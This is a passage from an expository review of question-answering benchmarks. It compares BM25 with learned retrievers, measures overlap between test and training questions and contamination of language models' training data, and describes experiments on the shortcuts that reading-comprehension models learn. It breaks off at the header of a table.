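Neither gap isolates the effect of word overlap. The learned retriever has an advantage on the development questions because it trained on the same articles, and it may be at a disadvantage on the test questions for the same reason. TriviaQA is therefore the better test of whether keyword search has an advantage when question writers know the answer, and BM25 led by only 2.1 points on it.

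### Searching for the right paragraph

Ahmad and colleagues avoided the problem of training on SQuAD by using learned models that had not seen either dataset's questions. They measured how often each method ranked the right paragraph first. Their main model, USE-QA, was trained on more than a billion question-answer pairs, mostly from online forums. They also tested a much smaller model for mobile devices and InferSent, a general-purpose sentence model not designed for question answering.

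| Right paragraph ranked first | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 51.7% | 6.6% |
| USE-QA | 53.3% | 24.7% |
| Small mobile model | 40.7% | 17.7% |
| InferSent | 27.9% | 8.2% |

BM25 almost equalled USE-QA on SQuAD but came last on Natural Questions. This drop is consistent with the lower word overlap between questions and answers in Natural Questions, but its size is hard to interpret because the two tests also differ in other ways.

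The SQuAD test has 18,896 candidate paragraphs and the Natural Questions test has 58,699, so Natural Questions has more paragraphs that could outrank the right one. The effect of pool size can be large. In the study by Jurczyk and colleagues, a search of 28.7 million paragraphs placed the right one among the first five for 35.1% of SQuAD questions, whereas BM25 did so for 70.2% in Ahmad and colleagues' much smaller pool. But pool size affects every method, and USE-QA's score on Natural Questions was almost half its SQuAD score, while BM25's was only an eighth.

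Search-derived datasets are biased towards answers that traditional search can already find. That bias should have helped BM25 on Natural Questions, so it cannot explain BM25's low score there.

Even so, BM25's 6.6% is surprisingly low. In the same test, the right paragraph was among its first ten results for only 17.5% of the questions. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* reports that BM25 found a passage containing the answer string among its first 20 results for 59.1% of Natural Questions, although it was searching 21 million passages. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since Ahmad and colleagues accepted only the annotated paragraph. Titles may also matter, because each passage in the 21-million-passage collection begins with the title of its article, which would supply a missing name in cases like the question about John Wilkes Booth's hair.

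The implementation may also have lowered BM25's score on Natural Questions. Ahmad and colleagues used a public BM25 program with its default settings, and it was so slow that they ran only the first 10,000 questions of each dataset. The queries in Natural Questions are in lower case, so a program that treated "booth" and "Booth" as different words would miss most names. The comparison is good evidence that keyword search is weaker on Natural Questions than on SQuAD, but BM25 could probably score higher than 6.6%.

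### Later results on TriviaQA

BM25 kept its lead on TriviaQA for about a year, until *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* introduced a learned retriever called DPR in 2020. After training on TriviaQA, DPR returned a passage containing the answer string in its top 20 results for 79.4% of the test questions, compared with 66.9% for BM25. With reading models of the same design, exact match was 56.8 using DPR and 52.4 using BM25.

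DPR differs from ORQA in several ways that could account for this. Its vectors have 768 numbers instead of 128, and it trains on questions paired with passages. For each question, its training also includes a distractor, which is a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that does not contain the answer string. DPR could learn from these distractors that a passage can share words with the question without answering it. Adding one distractor per question raised top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions from 73.0% to 78.0%, and top-5 accuracy from 55.8% to 65.8%.

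The gap in search accuracy on TriviaQA was partly due to a weak baseline. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) reran DPR with their own software and got almost the same results as the original paper, but their BM25 scores were higher than the original BM25 scores on all five datasets. They could not determine why because the original BM25 code was not public. The DPR model in this table was trained on four of the datasets but not on SQuAD.

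| Answer string in the first 20 passages | BM25, 2020 | BM25, 2021 rerun | DPR, 2021 rerun | BM25 and DPR combined, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 62.9% | 79.5% | 82.6% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 62.4% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| CuratedTrec | 70.9% | 80.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 76.4% | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 71.1% | 52.0% | 75.1% |

With the better BM25, DPR's lead on TriviaQA shrinks from about 12 points to 2.5. DPR leads by 8 to 17 points on the three datasets where the people asking the questions did not know the answers. Lee and colleagues' claim that BM25 beats learned retrieval on TriviaQA no longer holds, but keyword search still comes closer to learned retrieval there than on the other three datasets.

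These percentages are somewhat too high for both methods, because a passage can contain the answer string without supporting the answer. Training DPR on passages that BM25 had selected may also have narrowed the gap between the two methods on TriviaQA. The effect was probably small, since training on such passages instead of the marked ones lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by only about a point.

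On SQuAD, BM25 beat even a version of DPR trained on that dataset, by 68.8% to 63.2%. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* suggests the same two causes as Lee and colleagues, high word overlap and the small number of articles. The small number of articles cannot explain why the version of DPR in the table did badly, because that version was not trained on SQuAD.

A version of DPR trained only on Natural Questions reached 69.9% on WebQuestions and 86.3% on CuratedTrec, higher than even the stronger BM25 results. Since DPR did well on these new questions from people who were looking for information, unfamiliarity alone does not explain its poor results on SQuAD either. High word overlap is a plausible reason, though SQuAD also contains many questions that are unclear without their passage.

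Combining BM25 and DPR gave better results than either alone on every dataset. According to Ma and colleagues, the two methods' top 20 passages for TriviaQA had a Jaccard overlap (shared passages divided by all distinct passages across the two lists) of 9.2%, which means they shared only three or four passages out of 20. The methods often succeed on different questions, so similar average scores do not mean that they retrieve the same passages.

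Learned retrievers have since improved. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) reports that the top-ranked passage contained the answer string more often with a system trained to find individual phrases than with DPR, by 8.1 percentage points on TriviaQA, although the two systems were similar over the first 20 passages. *Rankify* (2025), which presents a toolkit for running many retrievers in the same way, reports top-1 accuracy on TriviaQA of 57.5% for DPR and 61.6% for a version with additional pretraining.

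### Queries generated from the passage

The problem with SQuAD's questions has returned in benchmarks that use queries from language models. Like SQuAD's crowdworkers, a model that writes a question about a passage it has been given can easily reuse the passage's words.

*FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, built from patents for products such as coatings, cosmetics and adhesives. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each query so that one passage answers it and two similar passages do not. A second model discarded any query for which it could not pick out the right passage. In the harder version, a system must find the right passage among about a million, most of them from the same area of chemistry.

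The main measure, nDCG@10, depends on the rank *r* of the right passage. A query scores 1/log₂(*r* + 1) if the passage is among the first ten and zero otherwise, so first place scores 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. BM25 averaged 0.375. The best untuned model in the main comparison, Qwen3-Embed, averaged 0.232, and a model specialised in chemistry averaged 0.246 in a separate test. OpenAI's larger embedding model averaged 0.009. Of the models that Venugopal and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own data, only Qwen3-Embed beat BM25, with an average of 0.409.

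Venugopal and colleagues expected BM25 to do well because the queries come from the passages. To measure how much this helped, they had GPT-4o produce three new versions of 1,500 queries. For the first, it gave each query a single ordinary rewrite. For the other two, it rewrote each query up to three times to reduce its word overlap with the passage to 75% or 50% of the original level, with rare words counting more toward overlap.

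| nDCG@10 | Original queries | One rewrite | Overlap cut to 75% | Overlap cut to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-Embed, untuned | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.123 |
| GTE-large, untuned | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.117 |
| Nomic, untuned | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained on the benchmark | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.216 |

After one rewrite, BM25 still beat every untuned model. It fell behind two of them only when GPT-4o had to remove shared words. An ordinary paraphrase may therefore leave enough of the important words for keyword search to work, so a benchmark's makers cannot assume that paraphrasing alone removes keyword search's advantage.

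BM25 lost 77% of its score in the most heavily rewritten version. The learned models in the table lost between 45% and 52%, a large fall for methods meant to compare meanings. The rewriting may have made some queries vaguer, and Venugopal and colleagues had not yet checked independently that it preserved their meaning. The learned models may also have been using the shared words.

*IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tests retrieval with idioms. For example, a system given a text that uses "break the ice" figuratively should find texts that express the same idea in other words, such as "ease the tension", and not texts about actual ice. The team used one Gemini model to write the documents and another to write the queries, partly to reduce the overlap between them. They tested 24 embedding models and variants, and report that even the strongest relied heavily on shared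 words and similar topics. A learned retriever's success therefore doesn't prove that it searched by meaning.

### Using BM25 to check a benchmark

BM25 is useful for testing a benchmark because it only matches words and cannot recognize a paraphrase. If it ranks the right passage first for nearly every query, another system's high score on that benchmark is weak evidence of understanding.

Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, built this check into their preparation of 951 queries about 200 Wikipedia articles. They proceeded in four steps:

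1. A language model wrote queries about sections of text that a program had selected.
2. A filter rejected any query that shared a sequence of four words with its source text, or whose ROUGE-L score was above 0.35. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts have in the same order, even with other words in between.
3. The language model paraphrased the remaining queries, which then had to pass the same filter again.
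4. BM25 searched for the source text of each final query. It ranked a correct piece of text first for 36.3% of them.

For comparison, the figure was 22.7% for 4,303 questions from QASPER, a dataset of questions that readers asked about research papers. Kuehlkamp and colleagues conclude that word matching alone is not enough for either set.

That conclusion is right for most of the queries, but keyword search could still solve more than a third of the Wikipedia queries after two rounds of filtering. The filter mainly removes copied phrasing and allows rare names. BM25 ignores word order and can find a text from one or two such names.

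BM25 can also score poorly for reasons other than low word overlap. Kuehlkamp and colleagues deliberately made 250 of the Wikipedia queries vague, for example by writing "the commander" instead of a name. Another 201 need evidence from two sections. Questions about a particular research paper may not make clear which of the 1,508 papers in the search they refer to. In these cases, BM25 may fail because the query is ambiguous, and even a system with perfect language understanding might fail.

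The number of texts searched also affects BM25 scores, as it did in Ahmad and colleagues' test, so scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Reporting BM25 alongside a strong learned retriever on the same texts, with separate scores for queries with high and low overlap, is more informative. When Venugopal and colleagues separated BM25's results by overlap, its score on the original queries rose from 0.192 in the quarter with the least overlap to 0.508 in the quarter with the most.

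### When exact matching is the right skill

A good search system should sometimes match exact words, so a high BM25 score is not always the warning sign described so far. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for keyword search in *BM25 Wins at Scale*. They used a benchmark of 500 questions about a simulated company's internal documents, including wiki pages, emails and support tickets. They increased the collection from 1,144 documents to 511,959 while keeping the questions and the relevant documents the same. Each answer's score is the share of required facts it contains, or zero if the answer is wrong overall.

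BM25 scored 74.7 with the smallest collection, and the learned retriever scored 58.1. They scored 50.5 and 29.9 with the largest. The same language model wrote the answers in every case, so the difference comes from the search.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether BM25's lead depended on the wording of the questions by paraphrasing them. BM25 still scored 63.9 against the learned retriever's 51.8 on the smallest collection, and 60.1 against 49.9 on a collection of 2,254 documents. Copied wording therefore cannot explain the whole lead. However, the test used only about 150 questions and two of the smallest collections. Wang and colleagues also do not report how much word overlap their paraphrases removed, which matters because in FormBench, BM25's lead survived one rewrite but disappeared when the rewriting removed more of the shared words.

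Two features of the experiment may have favoured BM25. The learned retriever was a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better. The collection also includes 326 documents about the right subject that give the wrong version, date or decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching has an advantage with such documents, because they are close in meaning to the right document but differ in details such as a name or version number.

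Real company archives also contain outdated versions and near-duplicates. Someone who asks about a particular release of a product needs the document about that release, and a system that treats two version numbers as nearly equivalent has made a mistake. For such a request, matching the exact number is part of the skill the benchmark should test, not a shortcut. It is harder to tell whether employees would use the same words as the documents. The benchmark's questions can't settle this, because the people who wrote them, like SQuAD's question writers, could draw on the documents when choosing their words.

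A language model can also offset some of BM25's weaknesses by searching more than once. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let a model search with BM25, read the results and try again with different words. The model scored 69.4 on 150 questions with the full collection, compared with 54.8 for a single BM25 search. The same model scored 36.9 when it had to browse folders and look for files containing an exact string, without ranked results.

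## Test questions that repeat the training data

A system can score well on Natural Questions by remembering its training questions, so a high score doesn't necessarily show that it can handle new ones. This is true even though Natural Questions has less word overlap than SQuAD and is harder for keyword search. For example, one test question is "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and one training question is "who played pink in the movie the wall". A system that has stored the answer to the training question, Bob Geldof, can answer the test question without finding or reading a passage.

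Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured how often test questions repeat the training data in the open-domain versions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. None of these datasets contains exactly the same question twice. But their makers split the questions at random into training and test sets, so two versions of the same question could easily end up in different sets.

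### Counting repeated answers and questions

To count repeated answers automatically, Lewis and colleagues cleaned up the answers as they would for exact-match scoring. They then counted a test answer as repeated if any of its accepted forms was identical to an accepted form of a training answer.

Repeated questions are harder to count because their wording differs, so three annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset. For each one, they saw up to 50 training questions whose answers matched, contained or were part of the test answer. If there were more than 50, a program chose those that shared the most words with the test question. The annotators marked any training question that had the same meaning and the same answer. When two people judged the same 100 examples, they agreed on 93%.

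| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted forms per answer | 1.2 | 13.7 | 2.4 |
| Test questions whose answer occurs in training | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Test questions with a duplicate in training | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

TriviaQA has the highest share of repeated answers partly because it accepts so many forms of each one. Two answers match if they share at least one form, which is much more likely with lists of about 14 forms than with lists of one or two. If one question has the answer "United States" and another has "USA", the program would usually treat these as different answers in Natural Questions. In TriviaQA, both lists would probably contain both names, so the answers would match. Long lists can also produce false matches, for example if "Washington" is an accepted form for both a city and a president. The gap of eight percentage points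 between the two datasets is therefore weak evidence that TriviaQA repeats its answers more often. People judged which questions were repeated, and the two datasets have almost the same share of those.

A repeated answer may not help a system much, because some repeated answers, such as "India", "2011" and "8", could answer many unrelated questions. Repeated questions are a more serious problem, and most are easy to recognise. Of 100 question pairs that Lewis and colleagues examined, 81 differed by only one or two words, 14 required some ability to recognise a paraphrase, and 5 required more understanding. Repeated questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training data, which gives a model several chances to learn the answer.

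### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then compared the scores of seven systems on three groups of test questions. Three search Wikipedia before answering: DPR with a reading model; RAG, which writes its answer instead of copying it from a passage; and Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which reads 100 passages together. Two language models, T5 and BART, answer without searching any text. The other two systems can only copy answers from the training data. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions.

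| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, repeated answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5 | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying, matched by vectors | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Copying, matched by words | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

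Every system did best on repeated questions and worst on questions whose answers were new. The pattern was the same on TriviaQA, where FiD scored 87.5, 66.9 and 42.8 on the three groups and BART scored 67.3, 16.3 and 0.8. BART could hardly ever give an answer it had not seen in the training questions. T5, a much larger model, did better, probably because it had learned more facts from general text. On WebQuestions, T5 scored 22.0 on new answers, about the same as DPR, which could search Wikipedia.

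These systems differ more on new questions than on the test as a whole. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the Natural Questions test, new questions with repeated answers 31.1%, and questions with new answers 36.4%. Weighting the scores by these shares gives a rough estimate of how each system would score without the repeated questions. FiD would fall from 51 to about 41, T5 from 37 to about 15, and BART from 27 to about 5. FiD's overall score is about twice BART's, but on the new questions it would be about eight times as high.

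### A system that only copies answers

The two copying systems are nearest-neighbour baselines. Given a test question, they find the most similar training question and return its answer. One compares questions using vectors from the DPR retriever. The other uses TF-IDF, which, like BM25, gives more weight to rare words. Neither system uses passages or can return an answer that is not in the training data.

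The vector version scored slightly higher than BART on Natural Questions (26.7 against 26.5) and TriviaQA (28.9 against 26.7), and slightly lower on WebQuestions (26.4 against 27.4). The lead on Natural Questions is only about seven of the 3,610 test questions, so it's safer to call that result a tie. A tie is still a poor result for BART, because the vector version only looks up answers from the training data.

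On the repeated questions in TriviaQA, the vector version scored 81.5 and the full DPR system 80.4. Searching Wikipedia therefore gave DPR no advantage on these questions over copying a stored answer. The baseline still fails when it picks the wrong training question or returns a correct answer in a form that the test doesn't accept. The second kind of error should be rarer on TriviaQA, which may be why the baseline scored 12 points higher there than on the repeated questions in Natural Questions.

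The TF-IDF version answered 22.2% of Natural Questions correctly by matching words alone. It matched each test question with a training question rather than a passage, so measuring overlap between questions and passages would not reveal this shortcut.

### Are new questions simply harder?

As with low-overlap questions, the groups may differ in difficulty. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, should be rarer among the new answers. Questions that several people have asked are also likely to be about popular subjects, which Wikipedia covers well. FiD's fall from 71.3 to 34.5 therefore doesn't measure memorisation alone. Giving the same groups of questions to a system that had never trained on Natural Questions would show how much harder the new questions are.

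*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (2021) divided the new questions into those about a person, place or thing that did not appear in the training questions and those that combined familiar elements in a new way. For example, a system that had learned who directed *Jaws* and who starred in *Alien* might be asked who directed *Alien*. The table shows how far the strongest of six models fell below its full-test score on these questions.

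| Drop in score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| New combination | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| New person, place or thing | 5.4 points | 1.5 points |

Unfamiliar names were a fairly small obstacle, perhaps because a system that searches can look them up. Scores also depended on how common the question's type and subject were, and on whether the search found the right text. Rarity and failed searches therefore account for some of the drop on new questions.

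### Test questions in language models' training text

Lewis and colleagues could compare each test with a known set of training questions, but large language models also learn from vast amounts of web text, which may include the test questions. This is especially likely for TriviaQA because its questions and answers were on public trivia websites before they became a benchmark. *GLaM* (2021) reported that 2,121 of 11,313 TriviaQA questions, or 19%, shared a sequence of words with the training text of a Google language model.

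Such a match does not show that the model gained anything from it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimated the benefit for seven models from 2023, four from the Llama family and three from Pythia. They searched the training text for sequences of at least eight tokens from each test question and flagged questions with enough matching text. They then calculated

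estimated gain = score on all questions − score on unflagged questions

If a model scores 60 on the full test and 55 on the unflagged questions, the estimated gain is 5 points. Singh and colleagues tried four methods of measuring matches. With two of these methods, the gain on TriviaQA was statistically significant for all seven models. On Natural Questions, it was significant for only one or two models, whichever method was used.

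*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used the same approach and flagged 52% of Natural Questions, but estimated that the overlap raised scores by only 1.6, 0.9 and 0.8 points for its three model sizes. One possible reason is that a question may appear in the training text without its answer. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching web text, found some benchmark questions without their answers, although most appeared with them. Short matches can also be ordinary phrases or titles.

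These estimates have the same weakness as the comparison between repeated and new questions. Popular facts appear more often on the web and are easier to learn from other pages, so a model might do better on the flagged questions even if it had never seen them.

Training a model with and without the matching text is a stronger test. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes two training runs of 100 billion tokens each, one with benchmark material in the data and one without. Removing this material substantially lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, another reading comprehension dataset. Some public training collections, such as Flan, contained complete validation or test sets rewritten with templates.

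Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memorised test answers, because the developers also removed the benchmarks' training questions, including more than 60,000 for DROP. The model without the copies therefore had less practice at the task. Copies also didn't always help, since the data contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the model did better on GSM8K after the developers removed it. *Olmo 3* gives another team's possible explanation, which is that the copies were in a different format from the test.

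### Remembering a fact or remembering the test

More recent models answer most TriviaQA questions without a passage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots, and they scored between 84% and 89%. To check whether the models had memorised the test, the researchers gave them five solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A model that has memorised a test set may go on to write out other questions from it. The researchers counted a test question as leaked only if a model wrote it word for word with a correct answer.

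| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA questions leaked | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| TriviaQA score | 86.0% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| Score with leaked questions marked wrong | 85.7% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% |
| OpenBookQA questions leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |

ERNIE reproduced most of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, often in the original order, so the method can detect a memorised test. The TriviaQA result suggests that these models had not learned that dataset as a single file, but it is weaker evidence about individual questions. A model trained on a quiz page might recall the answer to a question from that page when prompted with it, but not generate the question after an unrelated one. The method also ignores paraphrases, so it would have missed every repeated question that Lewis and colleagues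 found. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which did not test Natural Questions, warns that finding no matches does not prove that the training data were clean.

In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead wrote questions that no model could have seen. They sampled 10% of the questions from seven datasets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and had GPT-5 replace the real names with invented ones, such as "Lila Starling" for "Taylor Swift". They also had GPT-5 write encyclopedia-style articles containing the new answers, and added these articles to a copy of Wikipedia. The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, alone and after they trained it to search.

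| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 40.8% | 13.4% | 0.1% |
| Trained to search | 64.0% | 46.9% | 6.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that TriviaQA probably overlaps with the model's training data. But without search, any model would score almost zero on newly invented facts, even one that had learned real facts only from encyclopedias. The first row shows that the model knew many answers, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) makes the same distinction for newer benchmarks meant to test web search. With search turned off, the models answered an average of 38.9% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, but the paper does not treat this as proof of memorisation.

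The second row is more surprising because the search system had access to the invented articles. Stored knowledge may be much of the reason the model scores higher on real questions, either by supplying answers directly or by helping the model choose what to search for. However, four of the seven source datasets require several facts per question, so the invented questions are probably harder on average than those in TriviaQA. Some may also have become unclear when GPT-5 rewrote them. Giving the model the correct articles would show how many of its errors came from failed searches.

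When a benchmark is meant to test search or reading, it hardly matters whether a model has learned a fact from ordinary text or memorised the test question, because either way it can answer without the passage. The difference matters more when researchers use TriviaQA to measure knowledge. They then want to test whether the model has learned facts from ordinary text, so only memorised questions are a shortcut.

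### Why filters miss paraphrases

Developers try to remove test questions from the training data before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, describes a filter that looks for sequences of eight tokens from benchmark questions. The filter removed 88,625 documents, and most of the matches were nearly exact copies. Such a filter would miss the pair of questions about Pink. Seven of the test question's eight words occur in the training question, but the longest sequence they share is the four words "who played pink in".

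Loosening the filter creates the opposite problem. *FlexiSLM* (2026) compared a speech model's training data with 1,000 WebQuestions test questions and found 15 exact matches, or up to 69 when it also counted similar wording. It notes that short factual questions can occur independently in several public collections, so even an exact match does not prove that anyone copied the test.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. Scores rose on those test items and on others from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were merely similar to test items produced no such gain.

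Their experiments used code and reasoning problems, and the effect may be weaker for factual questions, where learning one answer rarely helps a model answer another question. If the effect does occur there, separating repeated questions from new ones, as Lewis and colleagues did, would not remove all of the advantage, because the scores on new questions would also be too high.

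## Which shortcuts models learn and whether training can remove them

A memorised answer helps only when a test question resembles a training question. A rule such as "choose the only date in the passage" can also work on entirely new questions, if many passages in the dataset contain only one date. To find out which rules models learn, researchers have built training sets in which they know which questions a given rule can answer.

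### Training with a known share of shortcut questions

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made an easy and a hard version of thousands of SQuAD questions. Models can answer the easy version with a shortcut, but they must recognise a paraphrase to answer the hard one. The paraphrases were produced by machine translation from English to German, then to Chinese and back to English.

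Their first dataset, on answer types, uses questions that begin with "who", "when" or "where", reworded so that at most 25% of their words, excluding stop words, occur in the answer sentence. The hard version keeps the whole passage. For the easy version, a program keeps the answer sentence but deletes any others that mention a person, date or place, whichever the question asks for. In the hard passage for "When did Luther graduate?", Luther enters university in 1501 and receives a master's degree in 1506. The easy passage contains only the 1506 date.

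The second dataset is about word matching and starts from questions that have at least 75% of their words in the answer sentence. In the hard version, a paraphrase that contains at most 25% of the question's words replaces that sentence. The easy version contains both the paraphrase and the original sentence.

Lai and colleagues trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures in which 0% to 90% of the questions were easy. On the hard questions in the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 fell from 69 when it trained without easy questions to 55 when 90% of its training questions were easy. Its scores on the easy questions changed much less. BERT showed the same pattern, as did both models on the word-matching dataset.

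Lai and colleagues conclude that shortcut questions make it harder for models to learn to recognise paraphrases. But each shortcut question in the training data replaced a hard one. The first dataset has 6,306 training pairs, so a mixture with 90% shortcut questions contains only about 630 hard ones, and BiDAF may have done worse simply because it trained on fewer hard questions. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would show whether the shortcut questions did any harm.

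### What the models learned first

The evidence about the order of learning is more direct. When Lai and colleagues trained BERT separately on the easy and hard versions of the answer-type questions, it reached a training F1 of 90 after 250 steps on the easy version and 350 on the hard one. When they blocked part of the output of BERT's last layer, it could reach an F1 of 91 on the easy questions with 96 of the layer's 768 units, but needed 384 for the hard ones.

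When models trained on a mix of easy and hard questions, scores on the easy ones rose fastest in the first few hundred steps. With 10% easy questions, BiDAF's F1 was at one point 27 points higher on the easy version than on the hard version. The gap then narrowed to 24 points as the model improved on hard questions. With 90% easy questions, its score on hard questions barely changed over the next 800 steps.

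Lai and colleagues attribute this to how models are optimised. Each training step changes the model in the direction that most reduces its total error. If 90% of the questions are easy, a model that has learned the shortcut already answers at least 90% correctly, and learning to recognise paraphrases can help only with the rest. If 10% are easy, the shortcut leaves far more errors to correct.

The remaining 24-point gap measures more than shortcut use. An easy passage has fewer possible answers, so a model that understood the text would probably also do better on it.

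### Position, answer type and word matching

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared three shortcuts with one another:

- Position: take the answer from the first sentence of the passage.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest sequence of words with the question.
- Answer type: choose the only name, date or other entity of the right type.

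They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions for which all three rules work, then tested them on questions for which only one rule or none works. On both datasets, both models did best when only the position rule worked. The models also did better when only one of the other two rules worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured how quickly the models learned from questions that only one rule can answer. They trained a model on a small portion of the questions, had it predict the answers to the next portion, and repeated this with more and more data. Each prediction adds −log₂ *p* bits to the total, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct answer. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit and 1/8 adds three, so a lower total means faster learning. The table gives totals in thousands of bits.

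| Only rule that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The bit totals are comparable only within a dataset because the training sets differ in size. Position was the easiest rule to learn in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching was easier. Word matching required far more bits than position on Natural Questions, perhaps because that dataset's questions share fewer words with the answer sentence.

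An obvious remedy is to add counterexamples, questions for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in a training set of 5,000 SQuAD questions. With 70% counterexamples to the shortcut of looking for the answer in the first sentence, BERT did equally well whether or not the answer was there. For the word-matching and answer-type shortcuts, performance on counterexamples and other questions still differed at almost every share, and they conclude that counterexamples alone are not enough.

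Here too, part of the gap may remain because one group of questions is easier for any reader. Equal scores don't prove that the training worked either, because a model trained mostly on counterexamples could learn to avoid the first sentence.

### Choosing among answer options

In a multiple-choice dataset, a model can compare the options with the text. Shinoda and colleagues define the word-overlap rule as choosing the option with the highest value of

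overlap = (option words that occur in the passage or question) / (all words in the option)

The score is the share of an option's words that match, so a short option can score higher than a longer one with more matching words. An option with three of its four words matching scores 0.75, while one with six of its ten words matching scores 0.6.

Shinoda and colleagues compared the word-overlap rule with a rule that ignores the passage and looks for a single word that is unusually common in correct options. That word is "and" in RACE, a set of English exam questions, and "a" in ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. Early in training, the models did better on questions that only the overlap rule could answer, but by the end they did better on those that only the single-word rule could answer. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the design of these models lets them compare words from the start,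 whereas learning to connect one word with correct answers takes hundreds of training steps. On RACE, for models to score equally well on questions where a rule works and questions where it fails, 80% of the training questions had to be counterexamples for the single-word rule and 90% for the overlap rule.

Dataset makers can also write options that make the overlap rule ineffective. For *QuALITY* (2021), Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired writers who read whole articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens, before writing questions with four options. Choosing the option that overlapped most with the article, without counting the question's words, gave the right answer to 26.6% of the questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The articles' length may contribute to this result, because a long article contains many common words and wrong options will often match it too.

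QuALITY had other weaknesses, however. The best model in the 2021 paper answered 43.3% of the questions correctly when it was given only the question and options, possibly by using general knowledge or patterns in the wording of the options. With excerpts from the article, it reached 55.4%, compared with 93.5% for people.

Such patterns are still common. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model reached 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, without using the image or the question. It also notes that a model that can answer from the options alone may not do so when it sees the question. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance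 in use only if the models reasoned before seeing the options.

### Adding questions with less overlap

Question generators trained on SQuAD add to its word overlap, as all four did in the 2021 study by Shinoda and colleagues, so generating more training questions with them is a poor way to balance the dataset. Given the passage about iPods and the answer to the question about "recreational use", one generator wrote "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?" This question has an overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.29 for the human one. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the added overlap partly to the usual way of scoring generators, which rewards similarity to SQuAD's own questions and therefore copying.

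They then made low-overlap questions by replacing words that also occur in the passage with random synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For example, "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?" The method can produce ungrammatical questions, such as "How many text file remain classified?" They added about 70,000 of these questions to the original training data. The table shows how exact match changed.

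| Change in exact match | Overlap up to 0.3 | Overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
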